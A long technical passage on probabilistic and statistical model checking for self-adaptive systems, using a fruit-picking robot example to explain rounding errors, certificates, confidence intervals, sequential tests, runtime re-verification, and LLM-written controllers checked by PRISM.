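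The example also exposes a fault in how tools compare a result with a threshold. If the threshold lies between the lower and upper values, a tool should return "unknown", but Hartmanns found that PRISM, Storm and mcsta all appeared to skip this check and return true or false.

### Directed rounding and exact arithmetic

Hartmanns solves this by rounding every lower value down and every upper value up. The true probability then stays between them despite rounding errors, and his implementation correctly returns "unknown" for the five-state chain. However, the two values can stop moving before they are as close as the user asked, and the tool then returns a wider interval.

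How much directed rounding slowed the program depended heavily on the hardware. On an Intel laptop, it roughly doubled the running time when the program switched the rounding direction with older processor instructions, and added almost nothing with newer instructions that include the direction. Hartmanns also had to inspect the compiled code by hand, because a compiler can merge two calculations with different rounding into one when it optimises the code.

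Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding and gives the robot's success probability as 1615/1772. Value iteration works badly with exact arithmetic because the numbers get longer with every retry (0.8075, then 0.899555, then 0.91004927) and soon take too much time and memory. Policy iteration works better. It fixes a strategy, solves the resulting equations exactly, switches to better actions where there are any, and repeats until no switch helps. This can still be too slow for large models, but on some models it beats approximate methods.

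### Certificates

Even a correct algorithm can have a faulty implementation. To address this, a tool can produce a certificate, which is extra output that lets a much simpler program check the answer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed such certificates for MDPs in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025).

For an upper bound on the robot's success, the certificate is a list of values, say *x* = 0.912, *y* = 0.960 and *z* = 0.730. The checker applies one round of value iteration to them and gets 0.912, 0.9595 and 0.7296. Because none of the values has gone up, a theorem about such updates guarantees that every value in the list is at least the true probability, so the robot succeeds with probability at most 0.912. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the list, and anyone can repeat it with a pocket calculator.

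Lower bounds work in reverse, with values that do not go down, such as 0.911, 0.959 and 0.728. This test is not enough by itself, because a state that leads only back to itself would pass with any value, even though it never reaches the goal. The certificate therefore also lists the number of steps from each state to the goal, and the checker confirms that the goal is reachable wherever the lower bound is above zero. When the manager has choices, the steps for a maximum probability may use only actions that support the claimed values.

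Chatterjee and colleagues added certificate generation to Storm and proved their separate checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. Between them, exact policy iteration and an adapted version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing the certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the total time and caused some further problems to run out of time or memory.

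Ordinary interval iteration in Storm, with the default rounding, produced many invalid certificates. An invalid certificate cannot establish that the bound is right, though the bound may still be correct. The adapted version combines directed rounding with smaller steps, which made far more of the certificates valid. The checks also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find bugs in their code.

### A machine-checked model checker

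The alternative is to prove the tool itself correct. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) does this for interval iteration with directed rounding. The work was motivated partly by errors in published work. For example, the description of sound value iteration contains a small omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models, and testing tends to miss such mistakes.

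They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the algorithm's lower and upper values enclose the true probability, and extended the proof to low-level code that a compiler can turn into machine code. They then added this code to mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. The verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions. It used about 20% more memory than mcsta's standard version and about the same amount as an unverified version with directed rounding.

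The proof guarantees that the bounds are correct, but not that they get close together in floating-point arithmetic, although they did in all 49 problems. The program that reads the model, the removal of end components and the code that converts the probabilities were still unverified, so a mistake in any of them could give the verified code the wrong model.

### State-space growth

The robot's chain has five states, including success and failure. Two robots together have 25 combinations of states, and ten have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Twenty have about 95 trillion, and storing just a lower and an upper value for each combination would take around 1.5 million gigabytes.

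Correcting the model can make this worse. To tell hidden fruit from exposed fruit, the chain needs two versions of each of its three working states, which brings the total to eight states. Ten robots then have about 1.07 billion combinations of states, more than ten times as many as in the largest problems Kohlen and colleagues ran.

Certificates are practical only for smaller models. With 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem, Chatterjee and colleagues usually produced one within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above 10 million. The number of states is a poor guide to the running time, since Haddad and Monmege's model has only 41 states but needs 7 million rounds of interval iteration.

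Some methods delay the problem. If the robots do not affect each other, the grower can analyse one and combine the results. If they are interchangeable but share a charging station, the grower only needs to record how many robots are in each state, which reduces the model of ten robots with five states each from 9.8 million combinations to 1,001. Baier and colleagues save time by splitting a model into groups of states that can reach one another and solving the groups in order.

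A tool can also leave part of the model unexplored and give every state there a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. For the robot, exploring only two picks gives bounds of 0.8996 and 0.9158. This works well when the unexplored part is unlikely to matter. When none of these shortcuts is enough, engineers usually turn to simulation, which provides statistical assurance instead of proof.

### What each output entitles a user to claim

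The table ranks the outputs from strongest to weakest. All the claims are about the model, including any estimated numbers in it, and whether they also hold for the orchard is a separate question.

| Output | What the user can claim | What could still make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds with a certificate that a verified checker accepts | The true probability lies within the bounds | An error in building the model or passing it to the checker |
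| Bounds from a verified implementation | The same | Also an error in removing end components or converting probabilities |
| An exact fraction from an unverified tool | This is the true probability | A bug anywhere in the tool |
| Bounds from an unverified tool with directed rounding | The true probability lies within the bounds | A bug anywhere in the tool |
| Bounds from an unverified tool with ordinary rounding | The true probability lies within or very near the bounds, if rounding errors stayed small | A bug, or rounding errors of unknown size |
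| A single number from standard value iteration | The true probability is at least about this high | The same, and the true value may be far higher |

The certificate ranks above the verified implementation because its checker works on the original MDP and so does not depend on unverified code to remove the end components. An exact fraction is more precise than an interval, but it is no better protected against bugs.

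The numbers behind a "true" or "false" result are more useful than the result alone because they show how close the probability is to the threshold. The robot's success probability exceeds 0.90 by about 0.011, so ordinary interval iteration is good enough for the grower. A result within 10⁻¹⁵ of its threshold would need directed rounding or exact arithmetic.

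## Estimating the probability by simulation

Simulation avoids the explosion of states because the computer never builds the whole model. To simulate twenty robots, it stores only the current state of each one, draws random numbers to decide what happens next, and continues until the run ends. Statistical model checking turns many such runs into a verdict on a requirement. For the grower's requirement of at least 0.90, the procedure is:

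1. Choose a confidence level and a number of runs.
2. Simulate the runs and count those in which the robot gets the fruit.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the success probability from the count.
4. Return "yes" if the whole interval is at or above 0.90, "no" if the whole interval is below it, and "unknown" otherwise.

Picks from the same tree may depend on each other, but simulated runs are independent as long as the random number generator is good. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) also requires that the model assign definite probabilities to its runs, that every run show within a finite time whether it satisfies the property, and that the model leave no choices open. The model need not be a Markov chain, so the simulator can keep track of a particular fruit hanging behind a branch.

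The last condition matters for adaptation, because an MDP has no single probability to estimate until someone fixes a strategy. In the experiments for *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues settled open choices at random, with equal probabilities. For the robot, this means retrying after half of the failed picks, which gives a success probability of 0.869. That figure lies between the worst case (0.8075) and the best (0.942), so it is not an estimate of either.

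### Coverage

The coverage of a procedure is the probability that the interval it produces contains the true value. A sound procedure has coverage of at least the stated confidence level whatever the true value is. Good average coverage across all possible values is not enough, because the robot has only one success probability, and coverage may be too low at that value.

The textbook interval uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed share as following a bell curve around the true probability. At 95% confidence, it extends 1.96 estimated standard deviations to each side of the share. Suppose the robot hits a branch in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, and the grower simulates 1,000 attempts. There is a 37% chance that no collision appears, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true probability.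 The "95%" interval therefore contains the true probability only about 63% of the time. According to *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008), this shortfall can persist for rare events even with very large samples.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count instead. Its lower end is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and its upper end is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. If the grower sees no collisions in 1,000 runs, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0037. Whatever the true probability is, this method has at least a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains it.

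| 95% interval | No collisions in 1,000 runs | 8,841 successes in 9,701 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | 0.9057 to 0.9170 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.0037 | 0.9055 to 0.9169 |
| Okamoto | 0 to 0.0429 | 0.8976 to 0.9251 |

With 8,841 successes in 9,701 runs, Clopper-Pearson verifies the requirement of 0.90, but the Okamoto bound leaves it undecided. The Okamoto bound would need about 14,300 runs with the same share of successes to verify it. The normal approximation gives almost the same result as Clopper-Pearson here, which is probably why its faults are easy to overlook.

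Budde and colleagues report that Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs for a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, with the worst case occurring when half the runs succeed. The Okamoto bound needs 18,445. They recommend Clopper-Pearson and say that tools should not use Okamoto to estimate probabilities.

### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers, covering releases up to 2024. Of the 8 tools that estimate probabilities from a number of runs fixed by the user, 5 used a sound method, though 3 of those 5 used Okamoto. When the user instead asks for an interval of a given width (the sequential setting), only 2 of 10 tools had a sound default. PRISM's default was unsound in both settings. Budde and colleagues have since given their own tool, MODES, sound defaults.

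How much this matters depends on the model. In one small chain, a run yields a very large reward with probability 1/1,000. A nominal 95% normal interval computed from 500 runs contained the true expected reward only about 39% of the time. The chance that none of the 500 runs yields the large reward is 61%, which accounts for nearly all of the failures.

On 44 more ordinary benchmark problems, with 1,000 runs each, the normal interval did much better. Its coverage averaged 94.6%, with a low of 90.8%, and fell short by a statistically significant amount on 10 problems. An engineer with a comfortable margin could accept that, but the tool gives no warning when the model is more like the small chain.

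### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

In the sequential setting, many tools recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the width depends on the results. If the robot's first 36 runs all succeed, the 95% interval is about 0.10 wide. If 33 of them succeed, which is more typical, it is about 0.21 wide. A grower who wants a width of 0.10 would stop in the first case but continue in the second, so the procedure tends to stop when the estimate is too high. On the benchmarks, the normal interval with this stopping rule had coverage as low as 72.3%.

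A sound alternative is to calculate the number of runs in advance for the worst case, which gives the 9,701 above. Another is to allot part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate. For example, the grower could allot 1 percentage point of the 5% to a first batch of 1,000 runs. If 911 succeed, the success probability is above about 0.885, and a second batch of roughly 4,400 runs gives a half-width of 0.01 with the remaining 4 points, for a total of about 5,400 runs.

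The same mistake affects methods that learn an MDP's transition probabilities from samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that most earlier work reused the full confidence level each time it recomputed its intervals, which invalidates the correctness proofs. Anyone who keeps sampling and recomputing will, with probability 1, eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, so the user can stop at any time. Its tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, though part of that reduction came from other improvements.

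### The sequential probability ratio test

A grower who only wants to know whether the robot meets the requirement doesn't need an interval. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes as the traditional choice for such questions, compares two hypotheses on either side of the threshold. Suppose they are a success probability of at most 0.89 and one of at least 0.91. The test keeps a running score, the logarithm of how much better 0.91 explains the results than 0.89:

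- each success adds ln(0.91/0.89) ≈ 0.022;
- each failure subtracts ln(0.11/0.09) ≈ 0.201.

To allow a 5% chance of each kind of error, the test returns "yes" when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and "no" when it reaches −2.94. These limits are approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that they keep the sum of the two error probabilities within the requested 10%, but one of the two can slightly exceed 5%. For the robot at 0.911, the test takes about 1,100 runs on average, far fewer than 9,701.

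In exchange for this saving, the user accepts that the test may give a wrong answer when the true probability is in the indifference region, between 0.89 and 0.91. In the windy week, the robot's true success probability is 0.896, which violates the requirement, yet the test returns "yes" nearly one time in four. Narrowing the region to between 0.898 and 0.902 makes that error very unlikely, but the test then needs about 17,000 runs on average.

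Reijsbergen and colleagues show that every test has a drawback when the true probability is close to the threshold. Wald's test can be wrong more often than its stated error rate. A sound interval from a fixed number of runs keeps its error rate but often returns "unknown". Other tests keep their error rate and always reach a conclusion, but they may need an extremely large number of runs. For a safety requirement, "unknown" is usually the most acceptable of these drawbacks, because nobody will mistake it for approval.

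### Expected costs

Each simulated run either succeeds or fails, so one run can change an estimated probability only by a limited amount. But the cost of a run, such as the time taken by a robot that always retries, may have no upper limit. Nobody can rule out, from samples alone, a run so rare that it never appeared and with a cost so high that it dominates the average. When costs are unbounded, simulation can therefore give a sound lower bound on the expected cost, but no useful upper bound without further information about the model.

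For a finite Markov chain, such information exists in theory. If every state can reach the end of the run, very long runs must be very rare, and the number of states and the smallest transition probability bound how much they can contribute. But this bound is far too loose to use. For one class of five-state chains, Budde and colleagues calculate that it allows for more than 100 million rounds of five steps each.

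The practical method uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a confidence band around the whole distribution of costs. To get a lower bound on the average cost, the tool replaces the highest costs with zeros and averages again. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, it replaces 4.3% of the costs, and this share shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Simulation can therefore refute the grower's limit of 3.8 units on the expected time but never verify it. Even refuting it for constant retrying, where the true expected time is 3.88 units, takes roughly 110,000 runs. If the manager gives up after a fixed number of picks, each run has a maximum time, so a two-sided interval becomes possible.

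The grower could also ask for the time within which 95% of fruits are finished, which is arguably closer to what someone planning a working day needs to know. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the same band to bound such quantiles. On a model with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs gave an interval from 11.82 to infinity for the expected cost, but from 10 to 11 for the cost that 30% of runs do not exceed. For a robot that always retries, 1,000 runs would typically put the 95% time between 9 and 15 units, and 10,000 runs would put it at 9.

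### Rare events

An error of 0.01 is useless when an event's probability *p* is small, so engineers usually want an error relative to *p*. By the normal approximation, estimating *p* to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384/*p* runs. Suppose the grower wants to know how often a robot that always retries fails six picks on the same fruit. In the original chain, each try ends in a failed pick with probability 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425, so six failures have probability 0.1425⁶, or about 8.4 in a million. Plain simulation would need about 46 million runs for that accuracy. Exhaustive model checking does not have this problem, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out, but it requires a model small enough to explore.

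**Importance sampling** changes the probabilities so that the event happens more often, then corrects for the change. If the simulated robot fails 90% of its picks instead of 15%, about 39% of runs reach a sixth failure. Each of those runs counts as (0.15/0.90)⁶, or 1/46,656, of a run. About 600 runs are enough. If positioning always succeeded and every pick failed in the simulation, every run would reach the sixth failure with the same weight, so a single run would give the exact answer.

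This works well because the robot's chain is tiny. In a larger model, finding the ideal probabilities typically means going through all the transitions, which simulation was supposed to avoid. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) adds that the error is hard to bound formally without a guarantee that the changed model is ideal. The outcomes are also no longer just 0 or 1, so the usual tests do not directly apply, as *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation* notes.

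**Importance splitting** leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to the event into levels. For the robot, each level is one more failed pick. In one version, the computer simulates a batch of runs from the start and saves the states of those that reach the first level. It then starts the next batch from these states, and repeats this until the last level. The estimate is the product, over the six batches, of the share of runs that reach the next level. About 14,000 runs per level are enough, or 83,000 in all, and each run simulates at most one pick.

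The robot's levels are obvious, but *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that in general the method's efficiency depends strongly on where engineers put them. Usable confidence intervals exist for splitting, but their guarantees are typically asymptotic and so hold only in the limit of many runs. The 2024 survey by Budde and colleagues leaves sound intervals for rare events to future work.

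Rare-event estimates are also unusually sensitive to errors in the model. In the orchard where one fruit in ten hangs behind a branch, the robot fails six picks on about one fruit in 26, but the chain's estimate is one in 119,000. Importance sampling and splitting would both reproduce that wrong estimate very precisely. If the simulator included the hidden fruit, about 9,400 plain runs would give the right figure.

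## Repeating the verification while the system runs

Everything computed so far holds for one set of numbers, and in an orchard the numbers change. An adaptation manager can deal with this by repeating the verification during operation. For the robot, one round goes like this:

1. The manager records which picks succeeded and which failed.
2. It updates its estimate of the pick-failure probability *f*, for example with the Beta update.
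3. It computes the success probability for every retry probability *r* it could use.
4. It deploys the fastest setting that meets the requirement of 0.90.
5. If no setting meets the requirement, it switches to a fallback that the engineers chose in advance.

Suppose the manager can set *r* to 0.8, 0.9 or 1. In the windy week, when *f* is 0.20, it chooses 0.9, the lowest value that passes the check. If *f* rises above 0.526, even constant retrying (*r* = 1) fails the check and the manager needs the fallback, perhaps calling a human picker. The fallback is the only configuration the manager uses that hasn't passed a check, so the engineers need separate evidence that it is acceptable.

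### Preparing a formula in advance

Step 3 has to be fast. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) point out that engineers can't simply move ordinary model checking into a running system, which has little time and memory to spare. Instead, engineers can do the heavy computation beforehand, using parametric model checking. They leave the unknown probabilities in the model as variables, and a tool computes the property as a formula in those variables. During operation, the manager only has to measure the variables and put the values into the formula.

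For the robot, the formula is the one derived by hand at the start, *a*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *afr*). As Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson (2018), in *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge*, note, such a formula can also be solved for the setting that meets a requirement. For a threshold of 0.90, this gives

**r ≥ (0.90 − a(1 − f)) / (0.90·a·f)**

With *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, the smallest sufficient *r* is about 0.82, so the manager doesn't have to set *r* as high as 0.9. The formula also shows how strongly the result depends on each variable. In *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi also do this kind of analysis while the system runs.

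The main drawback is the size of the formulas, which Calinescu and colleagues describe as often extremely large and slow to evaluate. For a workflow with only six services, they had to simplify the model checker's output by hand to make it presentable. Their method computes formulas once for fragments that recur in a given kind of software. For example, if a system calls one service and tries a second only when the first fails, the operation succeeds with probability *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. The tool then combines these small formulas with one for the whole system. They report that the method is several orders of magnitude faster than the standard tools and produces much smaller formulas.

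For MDPs, the formulas can grow exponentially. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2012) instead extends PRISM with incremental methods, which reuse earlier computations when the model changes.

A prepared formula also works only for one model structure, so if the engineers discover that some fruit hangs behind branches, they need a new formula. The formula can also fail at extreme values. If a robot always gets into position, always fails the pick and always retries, its probability of success is 0, but the formula gives 0/0.

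### Simulating every candidate: DeltaIoT

When no formula is practical, the manager can simulate each candidate instead. ActivFORMS, in which the manager runs models that engineers have already verified, does this with statistical model checking. Weyns and Iftikhar tested it on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered radio sensors on the KU Leuven campus. Sensors far from the central gateway pass their data through other sensors. Average packet loss over 12 hours must not exceed 10%, and within that limit the network should use as little energy as possible.

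The network works in cycles of 9.5 minutes. In each cycle, the manager reads the traffic of every sensor and the signal quality of every link, and puts these values into its models. It calculates how much transmission power each link needs, then chooses how certain sensors should split their packets between two neighbours. The splits vary in steps of 20%, which gives 216 combinations. For each one, the manager simulates packet loss until it has an estimate to within one percentage point at 90% confidence, and then runs 30 simulations of energy use. It deploys the combination that needs the least energy among those with an estimated loss below 10%. At one point, it replaced a configuration that was losing 11.3% of packets with one that had an estimated loss of 9.5% and slightly lower estimated energy use.

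Weyns and Iftikhar compared this with two alternatives in 12-hour runs on the real network. In the first, a common conservative setup, every sensor transmitted at full power and sent all its packets to all its neighbours on the way to the gateway. The second used the same adaptation loop but checked each combination with PRISM.

| Approach | Mean packet loss | Mean energy use (coulombs) | Mean time to adapt |
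|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (ActivFORMS) | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| PRISM | 6.1% | 13.3 | 480 seconds |
| Full power, no adaptation | 2.6% | 17.2 | – |

Using simulation cut energy use by about 27% compared with full power and kept packet loss well within the limit. PRISM did slightly worse because it could check only about 8 of the 216 combinations in the 8 minutes allowed, while simulation gave rough estimates for all of them. However, PRISM analysed each combination it checked from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show how well a prepared formula would have done.

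The real coverage of the intervals can be below the stated 90%, because the simulation tool, Uppaal-SMC, stops as soon as its interval is narrow enough. The manager also compares the estimate, rather than the upper end of the interval, with the 10% limit, so it could accept a configuration with an estimated loss of 9.5% and a real loss of 10.5%. The measured loss of 4.9% is better evidence that this network met its requirement than any of the intervals.

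### When old data hide a change

A prior that was right at first can cause the same trouble as a wrong one if conditions change. Suppose the robot starts with a prior for *f* of 0.15, given as much weight as 10,000 observed picks. Then the season changes, the stems toughen, and *f* jumps to 0.35. At *r* = 0.8, the true success probability falls to 0.841.

In the next 200 picks the robot fails 70 times, which matches the new rate. The Beta update gives an estimate of (1,500 + 70)/10,200 ≈ 0.154, and the model still predicts a success probability of 0.910, so the manager does not change *r*. If failures continue at the new rate, the estimate takes about 2,340 picks to pass 0.188, where the predicted success probability drops below 0.90. By then the robot has tried about 1,810 fruits and lost roughly 150 that it would have picked if it had always retried.

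The calculation is correct for a constant *f*, and the large prior would help if *f* were constant. A manager that uses only the last 200 picks gets an estimate of 0.35, calculates that *r* = 0.8 fails, and switches to *r* = 1, which restores the success probability to 0.925.

### Forgetting, and what it costs

A window like this is the simplest way to discard old picks. Discounting reduces their weight gradually. Before each new pick, the manager multiplies both the strength of its estimate and the number of failures behind it by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.995, the strength settles at 200 picks, however long the robot has been working, and a pick from 1,000 picks ago carries less than 1% of the weight of the latest one.

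Change-point detection keeps all the data until there is evidence of a change, then discards the data from before the change. A common version is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which is related to Wald's sequential test. For the robot, the manager could keep a score that starts at 0. Each failed pick adds 3 points and each successful pick subtracts 1, but the score never goes below 0. At *f* = 0.15 the score tends to fall by 0.4 points per pick, and at *f* = 0.35 it tends to rise by 0.4. The manager raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Weyns and Iftikhar mention an earlier adaptive system, based on control theory, that uses change-point detection to update its model during operation.

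With all these methods, detecting a real change faster raises the risk of reacting to chance. The first four methods in the table react when the estimate of *f* passes 0.188. Their delays are calculated as if failures arrived at exactly the true rate, while the delays for CUSUM are averages.

| Method | Delay if *f* rises to 0.35 | Delay if *f* rises to 0.20 | False alarms while *f* stays at 0.15 |
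|---|---|---|---|
| Prior worth 10,000 picks, no forgetting | 2,340 picks | 31,600 picks | Practically none |
| Last 1,000 picks | 190 picks | 760 picks | 0.06% of the time |
| Last 200 picks | 38 picks | 150 picks | 7% of the time |
| Discount factor 0.995 | 42 picks | 280 picks | 2% of the time |
| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | 43 picks | 550 picks | One per 4,900 picks |

CUSUM works well for the jump it was designed to detect, but it is slow to detect the smaller rise to 0.20, which also violates the requirement. How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. Here a false alarm makes the robot retry more than it needs to, which adds at most about 3% to the time per fruit, so a short memory is acceptable. If every alarm stopped the harvest, the longer window or CUSUM would be better.

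A short memory also makes verification harder. In calm conditions, with 30 failures in the last 200 picks, the Okamoto range for *f* (with *d* = 0.025) runs from 0.045 to 0.255. Even if *a* is known to be 0.95, the manager can't verify *r* = 0.8 over that range. It must set *r* to at least 0.882, although 0.722 would be enough if *f* were known to be 0.15.

The problem is worse right after a CUSUM alarm. If the manager discards everything before the alarm, it has no data about the new conditions and needs about 71 new picks, with failures at the new rate, before it can verify even constant retrying. It could instead keep the picks that led up to the alarm, but those tend to overstate *f*, because an unusually bad run sets off the alarm.

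### Controllers written by language models

Changing *r* is a small adaptation, but a robot that enters an unfamiliar building may need a whole new set of rules for where to go. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses large language models to write such rules and PRISM to decide whether the system may follow them.

Their system works in episodes, each a single run in one environment. Before an episode, the manager builds a model of the environment and checks its current controller against it. If the controller passes, the manager keeps it. Otherwise, it checks the other controllers in its library and switches to one that passes. If none passes, a language model writes a new one, and if that also fails, the manager defers the episode.

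Each controller is an ordered list of rules. One rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal with no chance of slipping into the path of a moving obstacle. The rules use features like "closer" instead of particular squares, so the same list can work on maps of different sizes. When a rule allows several moves, the deployed controller takes the first in a fixed order.

The language model writes a controller from a description of a few environments. PRISM then checks the controller, and the language model receives the failed requirements and the states where runs most often go wrong. This can repeat for up to seven rounds, in six or eight parallel attempts. A program then improves the best controllers with small edits, such as dropping a rule or adding a condition. In one example, a stored controller reached the second goal before the third with probability 0.793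 on a new map, short of the required 0.8, so the manager had a new controller written, which passed with 0.822.

Arya and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, where a robot must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move slips sideways 30% of the time. The controllers were written for small maps and tested on other maps, most of them larger. Controllers written by Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, passed on 91% of the random test maps and 89% of the maps that followed set patterns. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% and 60%. Controllers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on between 68% and 94%, and also beat the alternatives on both kinds of map. These percentages are shares of maps, not probabilities of success. If no controller passes on a map, the manager doesn't deploy one.

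On the random maps, coverage fell from 91% to 77% when the language model started afresh in each round instead of receiving PRISM's feedback on what had gone wrong.

The method failed on long games of Pac-Man, where the probability of being caught by a ghost had to stay at or below 0.56. No controller of any kind met this limit in games longer than 20 steps. The limit may have been too strict for the test to be informative, because at 50 steps even the best possible strategy would have been only 0.009 below it.

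Checking a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds. Having PRISM compute a strategy for one map was faster than generating a controller, but that strategy would work only on that map. Generating a controller therefore saves time only if it is reused. On the patterned maps, a controller made up for the time spent generating it after about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares, or three of 14 × 14. In ten randomly drawn sequences with 120 episodes in total, a library of three controllers served between 113 and 115 of them.

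### What the check does and does not make safe

The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the language model, because PRISM checks the rules themselves against the model of the environment. If the language model writes a bad controller, the controller fails the check and the manager doesn't use it. A poor language model therefore slows the process and leaves more episodes deferred, but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

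The check also relies on PRISM computing correct bounds and on the program that translates rules into PRISM's language being correct. Arya and colleagues use interval iteration with ordinary rounding, so rounding errors remain possible in principle. They tested the translation program on small models and compared PRISM's results with those of a separate checker, which agreed to within one part in a million.

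The biggest assumption is that the model of the environment is exact. Arya and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to their models. If the floor is more slippery than in the model, a controller that passed with 0.822 against a requirement of 0.8 may no longer meet it. Checking before every episode doesn't help if every check uses the same outdated number. Arya and colleagues plan to update the models from data collected during operation, which would bring back all the problems of drift.

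### Answers that arrive too late

A correct verification result is of little use if it arrives too late for the system to act on it. In DeltaIoT, the manager stops checking after 8 minutes. It then uses the best combination it has found that meets the goals, or switches to full power if it has found none. This rule is why the PRISM version still worked tolerably well after checking only 8 combinations.

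As a system grows, it can have too many candidates to check in the time available. Weyns and Iftikhar estimate that simulating the 1,296 combinations for a network of 20 sensors would take 3.6 minutes, while simulating the 7,776 for 25 sensors would take 26 minutes. Loosening the precision, chiefly from one to five percentage points for packet loss, would cut the time for the larger network to 6.5 minutes. The engineers could make up for the lower precision by tightening the limit on packet loss, but this would rule out some good configurations.

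Even a check that finishes on time describes the conditions when it started. ActivFORMS therefore assumes that the environment changes much more slowly than the system adapts. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) defines settling time as the time from detecting the need for adaptation to reaching the desired state. This measure leaves out the time before the change is detected. The robot with the large prior took 2,340 picks to detect the change, while computing a new *r* from the formula takes a fraction of a second.

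### Switching between configurations

Cheng and colleagues also stress that requirements have to hold before, during and after an adaptation. Verifying the old configuration and the new one separately doesn't cover the switch between them. Suppose the robot's arm can either approach a fruit from the left and withdraw to the left, or do both on the right. Neither routine hits the trunk. But if the manager switches from the first to the second while the arm is at the fruit, the arm withdraws to the right and hits the trunk.

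The simplest solution is to switch only when nothing is in progress. Arya and colleagues' manager changes controllers between episodes. DeltaIoT reserves the last 1.5 minutes of each cycle for sending new settings to the sensors, after the data have gone through. ActivFORMS updates the manager itself in the same way. It waits until all four parts of the adaptation loop are idle, saves their state, queues incoming signals, loads the new models and resumes.

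Weyns and Iftikhar used this procedure to add a limit on packet delay to the running network's requirements. The average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle to zero, as far as they could measure. Packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, energy use rose by 2%, and verification time nearly doubled, to 46 seconds.

Alternatively, engineers can verify a whole range of behaviour at once. At *f* = 0.35, the robot meets its requirement for any *r* between 0.945 and 1. Because a higher chance of retrying never lowers the chance of success, the manager can change *r* within that range at any time, even while the robot is working on a fruit. Similarly, when a rule list allows several moves, Arya and colleagues' check takes the worst case over all of them, so every controller that uses only allowed moves meets the requirements, even if it changes how it chooses among them along the way.

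### Errors that add up over repeated checks

Repeating an exact calculation adds no statistical error, but repeated sampling does. In 12 hours, DeltaIoT goes through 76 cycles and computes a confidence interval for the packet loss of each of 216 combinations in every cycle, for a total of 16,416 intervals. If each has exactly 90% coverage, about 1,640 of them miss the true value.

Most of these errors are harmless, because the manager deploys only one combination per cycle. But it uses the estimates to choose, and a combination whose true loss is just above 10% gets deployed only if its estimate is too low, so the selection favours the harmful errors.

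The remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the checks, as with several unknowns in one model. With the Okamoto bound, 90% confidence in all 16,416 intervals at once requires only about 4.2 times as many simulation runs. If the whole 37 seconds grew in proportion, adaptation would take about 2.6 minutes, still well within the limit.

If a system has no planned end, each check's share of the permitted error has to shrink so that the sum stays within the total. The manager can give the *k*-th check 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the permitted error, because these fractions never add up to more than 1. With a total error of 5%, the hundredth check needs about 3.5 times as many runs as a single check that used the whole 5%.

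More simulations are easy to run, but more picks in a real orchard are hard to get. Suppose the robot computes a fresh 95% interval for *f* from each day's picks over a season of 100 days. On average, five of the intervals will miss the true value of *f*, and the chance that at least one misses it exceeds 99%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about three times as many picks per day, or intervals about 1.7 times as wide. The grower can't make up the difference by combining several days of picks, because pooling old and new data is why the manager missed the earlier change in *f*.

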